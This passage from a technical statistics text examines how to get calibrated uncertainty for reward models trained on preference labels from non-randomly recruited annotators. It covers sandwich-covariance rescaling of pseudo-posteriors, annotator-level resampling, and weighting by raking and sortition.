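The estimate's standard deviation is now 0.19, three times what the pseudo-posterior implies, and the nominal 90% interval covers the truth about 41% of the time. The 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 109 labels from randomly chosen people who each label once.

| How 1,000 labels arise | J | J/H | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval |
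|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, one label each | 247.5 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Pool with quotas, one label each | 312 | 1.26 | 86% |
| Pool with random entry, one label each | 410 | 1.66 | 80% |
| Pool with random entry, 20 labels each | 2,266 | 9.15 | 41% |

For 1,000 labels from people who join at random and give m labels each, J = 312.5 + 97.7m. The constant comes from variation in the labels within each group, and the second term from chance variation in how many people from each group join. Asking the same people for more labels reduces only the first source of error. If the 50 annotators gave 200 labels each, the estimate's standard deviation would fall only from 0.19 to 0.18, but the pseudo-posterior's would fall from 0.064 to 0.020, so coverage would drop to about 15%.

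Quotas of exactly 40 and 10 people would bring J back to 312, but only because group membership is the sole source of correlation among a person's labels in this example. Real annotators also differ within groups. If each person's rate of preferring response 1 varied around the group's rate with a standard deviation of 0.2, J would be 1,500 even with quotas, and the nominal 90% interval would cover about half the time.

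### Misspecified models and composite likelihoods

The mismatch between H⁻¹ and the sandwich also arises outside surveys. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if the model is correct and smooth, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the same covariance as that estimate. This gives Bayesian credible sets their usual large-sample coverage. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) derives the posterior's limiting behaviour when the model is wrong.

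They found that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution and concentrates on the pseudo-true parameter, where the model comes closest to the true distribution. The maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the same value. However, the posterior has covariance H⁻¹ while the estimate has the sandwich covariance, so the credible sets are centred correctly but generally have the wrong width.

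Their example is a model that assumes normal data with variance 1 when the true variance is σ². The 95% credible interval for the mean has half-width 1.96/√n, but the correct half-width is 1.96σ/√n. With σ = 2 the credible interval covers 67% of the time, and with σ = 0.5 it covers more than 99.9%. Coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and more data do not correct it. The proof requires the posterior to concentrate at the usual rate of 1/√n. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* gives a related theorem that requires concentration but no particular rate.

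If the Bradley-Terry model describes the population correctly, the pseudo-true parameter for a weighted likelihood equals the population parameter, and only the width of the credible sets needs correcting.

A practical correction came from work on extreme rainfall. For some models of rainfall at many sites, statisticians can calculate the joint probability for two sites but not for all of them. They therefore multiply the probabilities for every pair of sites and use the product, called a composite likelihood, in place of the full likelihood. With 20 sites, each measurement enters 19 pairs, and the composite likelihood counts it each time as separate evidence. Fitting a reward model to 19 labels from one person as if they came from 19 people overcounts evidence in a similar way.

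Cooley, Davison and Ribatet (2009), in *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes*, proposed two corrections. The magnitude adjustment raises the whole composite likelihood to a power k, which widens the posterior by the same factor in every direction. The curvature adjustment instead evaluates the composite likelihood at θ̂ + C(θ − θ̂), where the matrix C satisfies

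CᵀHC = HJ⁻¹H.

This gives the adjusted log-likelihood a curvature equal to the inverse of the sandwich covariance, so the posterior's large-sample covariance is the sandwich covariance. Neither adjustment moves the peak of the likelihood.

They compared the corrections on 500 simulated datasets from a spatial process with three unknown parameters: its mean, its variance and the distance over which sites remain correlated. In the setting with longer-range correlation, unadjusted 95% intervals covered the three parameters 16%, 21% and 37% of the time. The magnitude adjustment brought coverage to 89%, 92% and 100%, and the curvature adjustment to 94%, 93% and 94%.

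### Why a single factor falls short

The power k in the magnitude adjustment is p/Σλ, where p is the number of parameters and the λs are the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J. These eigenvalues are the factors by which the variance should grow in different directions of the parameter space, but a single power scales the variance by their average in every direction. The adjustment is exact for one parameter, but with several it leaves some intervals too narrow and makes others too wide, as in the simulation.

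Preference data can produce a larger gap. Suppose each of the 50 annotators labels 40 comparisons. The groups divide as before on 20 of the comparisons, and on the other 20 both prefer response 1 at a rate of 0.55. The model has one contrast for each kind of comparison. H is 247.5 for both contrasts, but J is 2,266 for the contested one and 387 for the uncontested one, because group membership does not affect uncontested labels. The variances should grow by factors of 9.15 and 1.56, but the magnitude adjustment multiplies both by 5.36. A nominal 90% interval then covers 79% of the time for the contested contrast and 99.8% for the uncontested one.

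Rescaling by a single factor also leaves correlations unchanged. Suppose that, for both kinds of comparison, the rate were 0.80 in group A and 0.30 in the other group. A pool with unusually many members of A would then raise both estimates, and their correlation across repeated samples would be 0.86, but the pseudo-posterior treats the two contrasts as uncorrelated. For 90% coverage, the interval for their average would need to be 4.1 times as wide, and the interval for their difference only 1.12 times. This matters for any conclusion that combines contrasts, such as whether users from one group systematically get lower-scoring answers.

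Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, state that multiplying the loss by a scalar can match the two covariances only if J is proportional to H. They also prove that after a matrix correction the scalar no longer affects the width. This is because multiplying every weight by c multiplies H by c and J by c², so H⁻¹JH⁻¹ stays the same. In the two-group example, the corrected 95% interval is 0.20 ± 0.16 whether the weights sum to 1,000 or to one million.

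The total weight still affects the centre through the prior. Tamano and Tomo's theorem assumes that the scalar stays within fixed bounds as the sample grows, so it does not cover weights that always sum to 1. The theorem also allows a penalty that grows with the data, such as developers use to keep parameters small. The calibrated set then covers the penalised population value. For example, if the penalty shrinks a contrast from 0.20 to 0.15, a perfectly calibrated 90% set contains 0.15 in 90% of samples.

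According to Cooley and colleagues, a single factor may be preferable when the posterior has several peaks, because it leaves every local peak of the likelihood where it was, while the matrix adjustment moves all of them except the highest.

### The Williams and Savitsky algorithm

Cooley and colleagues built their adjustment into the algorithm that draws from the posterior, whereas Williams and Savitsky adjust the draws afterward. Their procedure also has to estimate J from the sample, because there is seldom a formula for how people enter a survey. It requires the cluster of each observation and the stratum of each cluster, where a stratum is a group from which the survey recruits separately. The steps are as follows.

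1. Draw parameter vectors θ₁, …, θ_M from the pseudo-posterior and compute their mean, θ̄.
2. Estimate H by adding up the weighted second derivatives of the log-likelihood at θ̄ and reversing the sign.
3. Pick half the clusters in each stratum at random, without replacement, and keep every observation in them. Double the weights, rescale them to sum to n, and add up the weighted scores at θ̄.
4. Repeat step 3 many times (Williams and Savitsky used 100 repetitions in their tests). The covariance of the resulting sums is the estimate of J.
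5. Find a matrix R₁ for which R₁ᵀR₁ equals the estimated sandwich covariance, and a matrix R₂ for which R₂ᵀR₂ equals the estimated H⁻¹.
6. Replace each draw θ_m, written as a row, with θ̄ + (θ_m − θ̄)R₂⁻¹R₁.

The half-samples in step 3 give the right amount of variation. If there are m clusters and the variance between their score totals is V, the sum over a random half has variance mV/4. Doubling the weights multiplies this by 4, which gives mV, the usual estimate of the variance of a total over m independent clusters. Sampling clusters with replacement would give only (m − 1)V, which is a negligible difference for 50 clusters but halves the estimate for two. The US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which Williams and Savitsky use as their main application, has two clusters in each stratum.

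In step 6, multiplying by R₂⁻¹ removes the pseudo-posterior's spread and correlations, leaving draws with variance 1 in every direction. Multiplying by R₁ then gives them the spread and correlations of the sandwich. With a single parameter, this amounts to multiplying each draw's distance from the mean by √(J/H). In the case with one label per person and random entry, this factor is 1.29, so a draw at 0.30 moves to 0.33. Hornby, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *csSampling*, describe R₂⁻¹R₁ as a multivariate design effect because it corrects each parameter's variance separately and also corrects the correlations. Their package for the statistical language R automates the procedure.

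This method mainly saves computation, because the analyst fits the model only once. A conventional resampling method would refit it for every half-sample, which for a Bayesian model usually means running the sampler 100 times. Here each half-sample requires only a sum of gradients at θ̄, and automatic differentiation computes these gradients, so nobody has to derive them. The estimate of H in step 2 is also quick to compute, but averaging the curvature over all the draws is more stable and more likely to give an invertible matrix, and Hornby and colleagues made that the default in their package.

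Many matrices satisfy the equations in step 5. Williams and Savitsky use the Cholesky decomposition, which yields a triangular matrix, and Tamano and Tomo use a symmetric one. If the pseudo-posterior is normal, every choice gives the same adjusted distribution, but if the pseudo-posterior is skewed, different choices can point the skew in different directions. Cooley and colleagues therefore chose singular value decompositions to preserve the directions of asymmetry.

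Some skewness usually remains after the adjustment, because the linear map stretches and rotates the draws but does not make them normal. Williams and Savitsky count this as an advantage over methods that draw directly from a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. In a small sample, where the draws' covariance differs from the estimated H⁻¹, the adjusted covariance will not exactly equal the estimated sandwich.

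A linear map can also push draws outside their permitted range. A preference rate of 0.95 could move above 1, although a reward contrast can take any value. *Sandwich-adjusted Bayesian copula inference and model checks for joint laboratory extremes* (2026) avoids this by converting bounded parameters to a log-odds scale before rescaling. For a reward model, the analyst can rescale the parameters and then compute the contrast for each adjusted draw. Tamano and Tomo prove that the percentiles of such a quantity form an interval with correct large-sample coverage if the quantity depends smoothly on the parameters.

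### Priors and parameters for individual annotators

The theory assumes that the data overwhelm the prior. This is reasonable for parameters estimated from every label, but not for a parameter that describes one annotator or a small group. Williams and colleagues found that the original software could mishandle such parameters because it computed H from the log posterior. H therefore included the curvature of the prior, while the prior adds nothing to J because it does not vary from sample to sample.

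Suppose the labels contribute a curvature of 10 for some parameter and the prior contributes 30. With a simple random sample, J is 10 and the sampling requires no adjustment. The pseudo-posterior's variance is 1/40, but the software computes a sandwich variance of 10/40² = 1/160 and so halves the standard deviation. Williams and colleagues propose estimating the prior's curvature separately and compensating for it. They also replace the half-samples with a jackknife, which leaves out one cluster or set of clusters at a time, because a random half of the clusters may contain very few people from a small group.

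Even so, the correction is more reliable for parameters shared by the whole population. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026), which applies it to childcare enrolment in US states, reports rescaled intervals only for national average effects and uses the unweighted posterior for individual states. In a reward model with a term for each annotator's personal taste, the rescaling would likewise apply only to the shared reward parameters, and the personal terms would need another method.

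### Annotators as the unit of resampling

In step 3 of the algorithm, the analyst must decide what counts as a cluster. Since each label in preference data is a row in the dataset, an analyst might resample labels, but this separates labels that came from the same person. With 50 people giving 20 labels each, the resulting estimate of J is about 410, the value for 1,000 separate people. The rescaled 90% interval is wider than the uncorrected one, but its coverage is only about 52%, compared with 41%.

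Resampling annotators keeps each person's labels together, so a half-sample contains 25 people and all their labels. The estimates of J then centre on 2,266, and coverage approaches 90% as the number of annotators grows. Hornby and colleagues use the same idea to explain clusters in surveys, noting that an analyst with repeated measurements of individuals can average them for each individual and then compare the averages. *Sandwich-adjusted Bayesian copula inference and model checks for joint laboratory extremes* applies the idea to laboratory tests in emergency care, with each patient as a cluster.

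With only 50 annotators, the estimate of J is uncertain. About ten members of group B contribute four fifths of it, so a few unusual people among them could change it considerably. The estimate also has rank at most 49, so it is singular for any model with 50 or more parameters. This is a serious obstacle for neural reward models.

If recruiters set quotas for groups A and B, the analyst should also treat the groups as strata when resampling and take half the annotators from each. With one label per person, ignoring the quotas gives an estimate of 410 instead of 312, and the 90% interval covers the true value about 94% of the time. With 20 labels per person and no differences within groups, the interval would be 2.7 times too wide.

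If annotators enter the data in larger blocks, the block is the right unit to resample. A developer who hires five labelling contractors, each with its own way of recruiting, should resample contractors. The estimate of J then uses only five totals, and even if these were normally distributed, a 90% interval for a single contrast would cover the true value only about 82% of the time. With one contractor, variation between contractors cannot be measured, and resampling within that contractor's workforce cannot show how different another workforce would have been.

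Estimating the J used in the correction requires a record of who supplied each label. Two datasets with the same labels and weights have identical pseudo-posteriors, even if one's labels came from 50 people and the other's from 1,000. For public preference datasets that do not reliably identify annotators, an analyst can compute H but cannot estimate J.

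## How well rescaled sets cover in survey simulations

Rescaling gives correct coverage in the limit of large samples. To measure how close coverage comes with a few hundred or a few thousand observations, researchers create an artificial population with known parameters, draw many samples from it, fit the model to each and count how often the credible set contains the true value.

### Two parameters under six sampling designs

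Williams and Savitsky tested their algorithm on a logistic regression with an intercept and one slope. For each of six sampling designs, they drew 100 samples of 200 people and aimed for 90% coverage. With 100 samples, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 3 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03), so they treat any result from 85% to 95% as close to the 90% target.

Two of the designs take simple random samples of 40 clusters with five members each. In one, the members' answers are independent, so the posterior needs no correction. In the other, all five members of a cluster give the same answer, as if 40 annotators had each repeated one label five times. The remaining four designs give people unequal inclusion probabilities, which depend on a variable that also affects the outcome but is not in the fitted model. Two of these four select individuals directly, and the other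 two select areas, then households, then one person per household.

| Sampling design | Intercept | Slope | Both jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, independent members | 89% → 86% | 89% → 90% | 93% → 87% |
| Clusters, identical members | 43% → 81% | 56% → 94% | 32% → 88% |
| Unequal probabilities | 77% → 88% | 83% → 91% | 74% → 93% |
| Unequal probabilities, stratified | 91% → 84% | 96% → 96% | 99% → 88% |
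| Three stages | 74% → 91% | 79% → 87% | 75% → 86% |
| Three stages, stratified | 77% → 95% | 80% → 87% | 74% → 87% |

Each cell gives coverage before and after rescaling. Across the twelve results for single parameters, average coverage rose from 78% to 89%.

With identical cluster members, the true variance is five times what the posterior implies. Coverage should then be 54% for each parameter and 37% for the joint ellipse, which roughly matches the results before rescaling. The fivefold variance is enough to explain the lower joint coverage, though Williams and Savitsky suggest that it arose because the design makes the two estimates correlated. After rescaling, the intercept's coverage was 81%, still three standard errors below nominal.

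Rescaling can also narrow a credible set. When Williams and Savitsky sorted the population by the selection variable and sampled separately from ten strata, no sample could consist mostly of people with high values. The intercept's design effect fell to 0.69, and the unadjusted ellipse was too large, with 99% coverage. Rescaling lowered the ellipse's coverage to 88%, but it also made the intercept's own coverage slightly too low. Annotator quotas could have an effect similar to stratification if they balance characteristics that strongly predict preferences.

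The same authors applied the method to data on about 42,000 adults in the 2014 US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, relating smoking to depression. The design effect was 1.88 for the intercept but only 1.12 for the slope, so a single correction factor would have been wrong for at least one of them.

### Parameters for groups

In these tests, every observation carried information about both parameters. Williams and colleagues call such parameters global, and their variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A local parameter, such as the effect of belonging to one small group, depends on only a small part of the sample, and its variance may shrink more slowly. Models usually give the group effects a shared prior that pulls them towards zero, with a strength set by another parameter, the group spread. A reward model with a term for each demographic group or each annotator has this structure.

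To test rescaling on such a model, Williams and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no outcome in a population with 30 groups of very different sizes. They drew 100 samples of 1,000 people under each of three designs and aimed for 95% coverage. The first design was simple random sampling. The second strongly favoured people who were likely to answer yes and members of groups with large effects. The third, a two-stage design, selected 100 clusters of similar people and then ten people from each, with a similar bias at both stages.

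| Design and adjustment | Fixed effects | Group effects | Group spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random: none | 93.0% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Simple random: original rescaling | 95.5% | 52.7% | 38.0% |
| Simple random: prior curvature | 99.5% | 89.6% | 46.0% |
| Simple random: Yeo-Johnson | 97.0% | 95.6% | 78.0% |
| Informative: none | 64.5% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| Informative: original rescaling | 71.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
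| Informative: prior curvature | 88.5% | 79.1% | 51.0% |
| Informative: Yeo-Johnson | 72.0% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Two-stage: none | 62.5% | 92.2% | 21.0% |
| Two-stage: original rescaling | 65.0% | 76.6% | 8.0% |
| Two-stage: prior curvature | 84.5% | 93.6% | 9.0% |
| Two-stage: Yeo-Johnson | 72.0% | 94.6% | 40.0% |

The fixed effects are the intercept and slope, which apply to everyone.

Under simple random sampling, the unadjusted posterior was already well calibrated. The original rescaling shrank the average width of the interval for a group effect from 1.28 to 0.41 and reduced coverage from 96.5% to 52.7%. The smallest groups have 100 members in a population of 10,000, so a sample of 1,000 includes only about ten people from each, and the prior supplies much of the information about their effects. The original software wrongly counts that information as extra precision.

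### Correcting for the prior and for skewness

The prior-curvature adjustment estimates the curvature of the prior separately, as H₀, and adds it to both matrices. With H now standing for the curvature of the likelihood alone, the adjusted covariance is

(H + H₀)⁻¹(J + H₀)(H + H₀)⁻¹.

When J = H, this covariance reduces to (H + H₀)⁻¹, the posterior's own covariance, so in theory the adjustment changes nothing under simple random sampling. But in the simulation with simple random sampling, it raised coverage of the group effects from 52.7% to 89.6%. Coverage of the group spread reached only 46%.

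The group spread has a further problem. It cannot be negative, and its posterior often has a long right tail that remains skewed even on a logarithmic scale. The sandwich covariance describes the spread of a normal distribution and may fit such a posterior badly. Williams and colleagues therefore apply a Yeo-Johnson transformation, which for a positive value x is

((x + 1)^λ − 1)/λ.

Setting λ = 1 leaves the shape unchanged, and smaller values shorten a long right tail. The method chooses λ separately for each parameter to make its draws as close to normal as possible. It then rescales the transformed draws, with the prior-curvature adjustment included, and transforms them back. It also estimates the curvature from the covariance of the draws instead of from second derivatives. Under simple random sampling, the method gave nearly nominal coverage for the group effects and 78% coverage for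 the spread.

Under informative selection, neither repair was best for every parameter. For the fixed effects, coverage was 64.5% without adjustment, 71% after the original rescaling, 72% with Yeo-Johnson and 88.5% with prior curvature. But prior curvature also made the intervals almost twice as wide under simple random sampling, where they needed no widening, and they covered the truth 99.5% of the time. Its better coverage under informative selection may therefore come from intervals that are generally too wide, not from an accurate estimate of the design's effect. Yeo-Johnson gave the best results for the group effects and the spread.

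In the two-stage design, the interval for the group spread contained the true value only 21% of the time, even before rescaling. If the interval were correctly centred, it would have to be about seven times as wide to reach 95%, which is implausible for this parameter, so the estimate itself is probably biased. Rescaling does not move the centre of the distribution, so it cannot remove a bias. Williams and colleagues suggest that coverage fell short because the samples were small and the designs strongly informative.

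The Yeo-Johnson method added only about ten minutes to a three-hour fit on 236,000 adults from the drug-use survey, in 42 groups defined by ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. It was less reliable on a subsample of 14,000 with very uneven weights, where its intervals for group effects were wider than those from refitting the model 100 times. A model with several layers of priors produced intervals too unstable to use.

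### Rescaling only the shared parameters

An analyst can avoid some of these failures by rescaling only the global parameters. JoonHo Lee did this in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts*, using a simulation based on a US childcare survey. Lee drew 200 samples of about 7,000 providers each from the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and aimed for 90% coverage. The main targets were two slopes describing how local poverty affects whether a provider takes infants and toddlers and what share of its places go to them.

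In the scenario closest to the real survey, the weighted credible sets covered the two slopes 58.5% and 62.5% of the time before rescaling. Rescaling raised coverage to between 82% and 88.5% across the scenarios. The simulation error is about 2 percentage points, so the lower results fall clearly short of the nominal 90%.

An unweighted analysis did better, with 89% to 93% coverage of both slopes even under strongly informative selection, but this depended on a correct model. When Lee let the slopes vary by state and fitted a model that ignored the variation, coverage fell to between 0.5% and 30% for the unweighted intervals, compared with 67.5% to 79% for the weighted and rescaled ones.

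The result for slopes may also not carry over to reward contrasts. In a logistic regression, selection that depends only on a yes-or-no outcome shifts the intercept and leaves the slopes unchanged, which may partly explain why the unweighted analysis did so well. A reward contrast for a single comparison is an intercept, and in the two-group example from earlier sections, leaving out the weights changes it from 0.20 to 0.85.

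Lee did not rescale the parameters for variation between states and recommends estimating them without weights. Unweighted intervals for these parameters covered the true value at least 91% of the time, except for one parameter in the most extreme scenario, where coverage was 77%. That advice suits a survey that includes every state, but it is less suitable when the groups are sampled with unequal probabilities, as individual annotators are.

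### Weighting the distribution of personal effects

If people with unusual tastes are more likely to become annotators, the personal effects in the pool have a different distribution from those in the population. Weighting the labels does not correct this. Savitsky and Williams (2019), in *Pseudo Bayesian Mixed Models under Informative Sampling*, therefore also weight the distribution of the group effects, which they call double-weighting. For a reward model with a personal term u_i for each annotator, their formula becomes

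p(θ, φ, u | labels, weights) ∝ p(θ) p(φ) Π_i [p(u_i | φ)^(w_i) Π_j σ(Δ_ij(θ, u_i))^(w_ij)].

Here φ contains the parameters of the distribution of personal terms, w_i is the annotator's sampling weight, and w_ij is the weight for a single label. The annotator weights sum to the number of annotators, and the label weights to the number of labels.

Adding personal terms to a reward model can undo the correction that label weights would otherwise make, unless the distribution of those terms is weighted too. In the two-group example, suppose each of the 800 annotators from A and 200 from B labels so many comparisons of the same kind that the data determine each person's contrast almost exactly, at 1.39 for A and −0.85 for B. Weighting the labels then has almost no effect. If the distribution of personal terms is unweighted, the model estimates the pool's average contrast, 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 0.85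 = 0.94, and the pool's variance, 0.80. Double-weighting gives the population's values, an average of 0.27 and a variance of 1.25.

The correct average here is 0.27 instead of 0.20 because the model now averages each person's contrast, while 0.20 is the contrast computed from everyone's pooled votes. An analyst has to decide which of the two the reward model should estimate.

The simulations in *Pseudo Bayesian Mixed Models under Informative Sampling* used a population of 5,000 people and 300 repetitions. Each repetition sampled groups, favoring those with high values of a variable related to the outcome, and then sampled half the members of each selected group. Weighting only the individual observations biased the estimated variance of the group effects. The bias was largest when the population consisted of many small groups, such as 1,250 groups of four, whose weights varied most. Double-weighting,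 which also weights the group effects, removed the bias, judged against a simple random sample from the same population.

If a survey samples people directly and groups enter only through their members, a group's weight is the sum of its sampled members' raw weights divided by the group's population size. For a group that appears in every sample, this weight averages one across samples. Broad demographic groups would therefore need little extra weighting, but annotators would need it whenever their chances of joining differ.

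Double-weighting corrects the centre of the pseudo-posterior but not its width. Savitsky and Williams warn that the credible intervals remain too narrow and propose rescaling them afterwards with the original algorithm. Later simulations by Williams and colleagues show that this rescaling is risky for the group effects and their spread, which are the parameters double-weighting is meant to correct.

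### Groups with enough data of their own

Rescaling works better for group effects when each group has plenty of data. Gao and Wakefield (2023), in *Pseudo-Bayesian unit level modeling for small area estimation under informative sampling*, study district-level estimates from national surveys. They fit a model with a shared prior on the district effects but compute H and J as if each district's intercept were a fixed parameter. The prior can then stabilise the estimates without entering the matrices used for rescaling.

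They simulated 20 districts, with 1,000 repetitions and a nominal level of 90%. In the two-stage design, each sampled cluster contributed five people.

| Outcome and sample per district | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, 30 people | 54% | 58% | 84% |
| Continuous, 100 people | 44% | 61% | 89% |
| Yes or no, 30 people | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| Yes or no, 100 people | 66% | 75% | 89% |

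More data lowered the coverage of the unweighted intervals, because they narrowed around biased estimates. The small number of clusters probably explains most of the shortfall that remains after rescaling. Sampling thirty people per district gives six clusters. When the variance is estimated from six independent, normally distributed totals, an interval based on the normal distribution covers the true value about 84% of the time. With 20 clusters, coverage is about 88%.

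Rescaling to get correct coverage also removed much of the model's apparent precision. For the continuous outcome with 30 people per district, it roughly doubled the average interval width, from 1.03 to 2.00. A simple weighted average for each district, with no model, gave intervals of width 2.17 and the same 84% coverage.

A reward model with separate terms for demographic groups could use this approach if each group had about 20 or more annotators, since each annotator is a cluster. Gao and Wakefield note that they cannot construct valid intervals for districts with very little or no data. In their application to measles vaccination in Guinea, they omitted one prefecture because its weighted estimate was a rate of zero, which left no variation for estimating the uncertainty.

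Terms for individual annotators are an extreme case because the data for each term come from only one cluster. If the model treats an annotator's term as a fixed parameter, that person's weighted scores sum to zero at the best fit, so resampling annotators gives an estimated variance of zero however inconsistent the labels are. An interval for one person's taste therefore has to come from the model and its prior, and its coverage depends on whether the model and prior describe that person's labels correctly.

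## Estimating annotator weights when nobody designed the sample

People join an annotator pool by signing up to a crowd platform, taking a contractor's job or pressing a feedback button, whereas an agency draws the sample for a survey. Each person's chance of joining is called a participation probability. As *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) explains, these probabilities are unknown, so analysts have to estimate them.

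*Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* (2020), which deals with volunteer health studies, assumes that everyone in the population has some chance of taking part, that this chance depends on characteristics the analyst has recorded, and that people with given characteristics take part independently of each other. Annotator pools can violate all three assumptions. People without internet access cannot join a crowd platform, friends may sign up together, and a taste for chatbots may affect both who joins and how they label. If taste does affect participation, the method in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* can still estimate participation probabilities, but only if the analyst has chosen the right statistical models for both participation and the outcome.

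### Matching the pool to census totals

The simplest method is cell weighting, which divides people into cells, such as age groups, and weights the annotators in each cell by the cell's population share divided by its pool share. The weights of 0.625 and 2.5 in the two-group example were calculated this way.

Calculating the weights from the actual pool removes one source of error. If 830 members of group A join instead of 800, each member's weight falls to 0.602 and the group still counts for half. This method lowers the standard error of the preference rate from 0.020, with weights fixed in advance, to 0.018, the same as with recruitment quotas.

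Cells become too small when there are many characteristics. Seven characteristics with four categories each make 16,384 cells, and nearly all of them would be empty in most annotator pools. Census offices also tend to publish totals for only one or two characteristics at a time. Raking needs only those totals. It adjusts the weights to match the totals for one characteristic, then the next, and repeats until the weights match all of them.

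Suppose the pool of 1,000 also leans young within group A, with 600 young and 200 older members of A and 100 of each in B. Each of these four cells holds a quarter of the population, but the analyst knows only that half the population is in A and half is young. Raking adjusts the weights until the weighted pool matches both of these proportions.

1. Multiply the weights in A by 0.625 and those in B by 2.5, so that each group has a total weight of 500. Young people now have a total of 625.
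2. Multiply the weights of young people by 0.8 and those of older people by 1.33, so that each age group has a total of 500. Group A now has a total of 467.
3. Repeat both steps until the totals stop changing.

The weights settle at 0.53 for young members of A, 0.92 for older members of A, 1.83 for young members of B and 3.17 for older members of B. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) describes such weights as the least dispersed that match the chosen totals. The calculation does not use the annotators' labels, so a developer can fix the weights before looking at any labels and use the same weights for every reward contrast.

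Matching the totals does not guarantee that each cell has the right share. Young members of A still have 32% of the total weight, although they make up 25% of the population. This does not affect the estimate if age shifts preferences equally in both groups. For example, if young people prefer response 1 at rates of 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B, and older people at 0.7 and 0.2, the raked estimate equals the population rate of 0.55. If the two rates in B are swapped, so that age has opposite effects in the two groups, the population rate is still 0.55 but the raked estimate is 0.58.

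*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) lists this as a weakness of raking, along with extreme weights, which analysts often trim, and inconsistent estimates when the chosen characteristics do not fully explain who takes part. Adding combinations of characteristics to the totals can make the calculation fail. In simulations for *All of Us*, a volunteer-based US health research programme, *RAILS* (2025) found that raking on single characteristics worked best when there were no interactions, but raking on combinations failed to converge in over 99% of 1,000 runs. Starting from weights estimated with a participation model solved this problem.

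The totals also have to describe the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) analyses a survey of 1,999 AI users and argues that raking the sample to the general adult population would add bias, because it would shift the sample towards the profile of people who do not use AI. A developer whose target population is its own users has the same problem, and the census has no totals for users. The paper instead combines census counts with assumptions about how AI use varies by age and education. Because these assumptions are strong, its headline results do not rely on the weights.

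Demographic data can also enter the preference model directly. HUMAINE, a language-model leaderboard, has 174,000 votes, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), and records each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes the leaderboard's model, a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties and adjusts for each voter's age, ethnic and political group. HUMAINE then averages the group results in census proportions. Like raking, the model adds up separate effects and omits their interactions. Averaging contrasts gives different results from averaging preference rates.

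### Weights from a panel lottery

Sana and colleagues get their weights from sortition, the method of choosing a citizens' assembly by lottery. They first set quotas that keep each category's share of the panel within 10% of its share of US adults, so a category with half the adults may fill 45% to 55% of the seats. An algorithm called LEXIMIN then constructs a lottery over the panels that meet these quotas. It makes the smallest selection probability of any rater as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. They use each rater's selection probability as that rater's weight.

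If the quotas cover a single characteristic, multiplying by the probability of selection from the pool to the panel gives the same weights, up to a constant, as dividing by the probability of joining the pool. A category with population share P and n_c of the pool's n members receives kP of the panel's k seats, so each member's selection probability is kP/n_c. Dividing by the probability of joining gives the cell weight, nP/n_c, which is n/k times as large.

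The approaches also agree when there are several characteristics, provided the quotas fix the number of seats for every combination. But Sana and colleagues set quotas for one characteristic at a time, so the algorithm determines how many seats each combination gets. In the four-cell pool, a panel of 200 must have 100 members from A and 100 young people. If young members of A get x seats, older members of A get 100 − x, young members of B get 100 − x and older members of B get x. The smallest selection probability is the lower of x/600 and (100 − x)/200, which is largest at x = 75. Everyone in A then has a probability of 1/8, young members of B have 1/4 and older members of B have 3/4.

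| | Young A | Older A | Young B | Older B | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Cell weights | 0.42 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.55 |
| Raking | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 3.17 | 0.58 |
| Sortition | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.60 |

The estimated rates assume that age has opposite effects in the two groups, and the correct rate is 0.55. Sortition does worse than raking here because LEXIMIN equalises the selection chances of people in the pool. Young and older members of A get the same chance, even though the pool has three times as many young ones and the population has equal numbers. If age had the same effect in both groups, raking and sortition would both give 0.55.

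Because a selection probability cannot exceed 1, sortition also caps each rater's weight. In PRISM, with 145 seats for 1,394 raters, the average probability is 0.104, so no rater can have more than 9.6 times the average weight. The cap limits the variance but leaves very rare groups with less influence than their share of the population.

### Sortition weights on PRISM

PRISM suits this experiment because it records raters' demographics. Its raters scored several responses at each turn of a conversation, and Sana and colleagues turned every difference in score, however small, into a comparison, which gave them 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters.

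Sana and colleagues drew the panel from PRISM's whole international pool to have enough candidates to meet quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet them had 145 members, of whom 56 came from the US part of the study and 27 from the UK part. The panel therefore resembles US adults on these seven characteristics, but most of its members took part in other countries, and differences between countries remain uncorrected.

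They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the unweighted data, the weighted data, the panel's 5,737 comparisons and PRISM's own US-representative subset, which has 9,541 comparisons from 230 raters. They tested the models on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults helped write. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The unweighted model lost to the weighted model in 52.0% of rankings (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%) and to the panel model in 61.8% (60.2% to 63.4%).

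These intervals come from resampling the questions, so they indicate how much the win rates might change if the same models answered other questions of this kind. They do not cover the choice of raters, because Sana and colleagues drew one panel and did not resample the pool. When 145 randomly chosen people vote on a comparison that splits the population evenly, the vote share has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a second panel could have taught the model noticeably different preferences.

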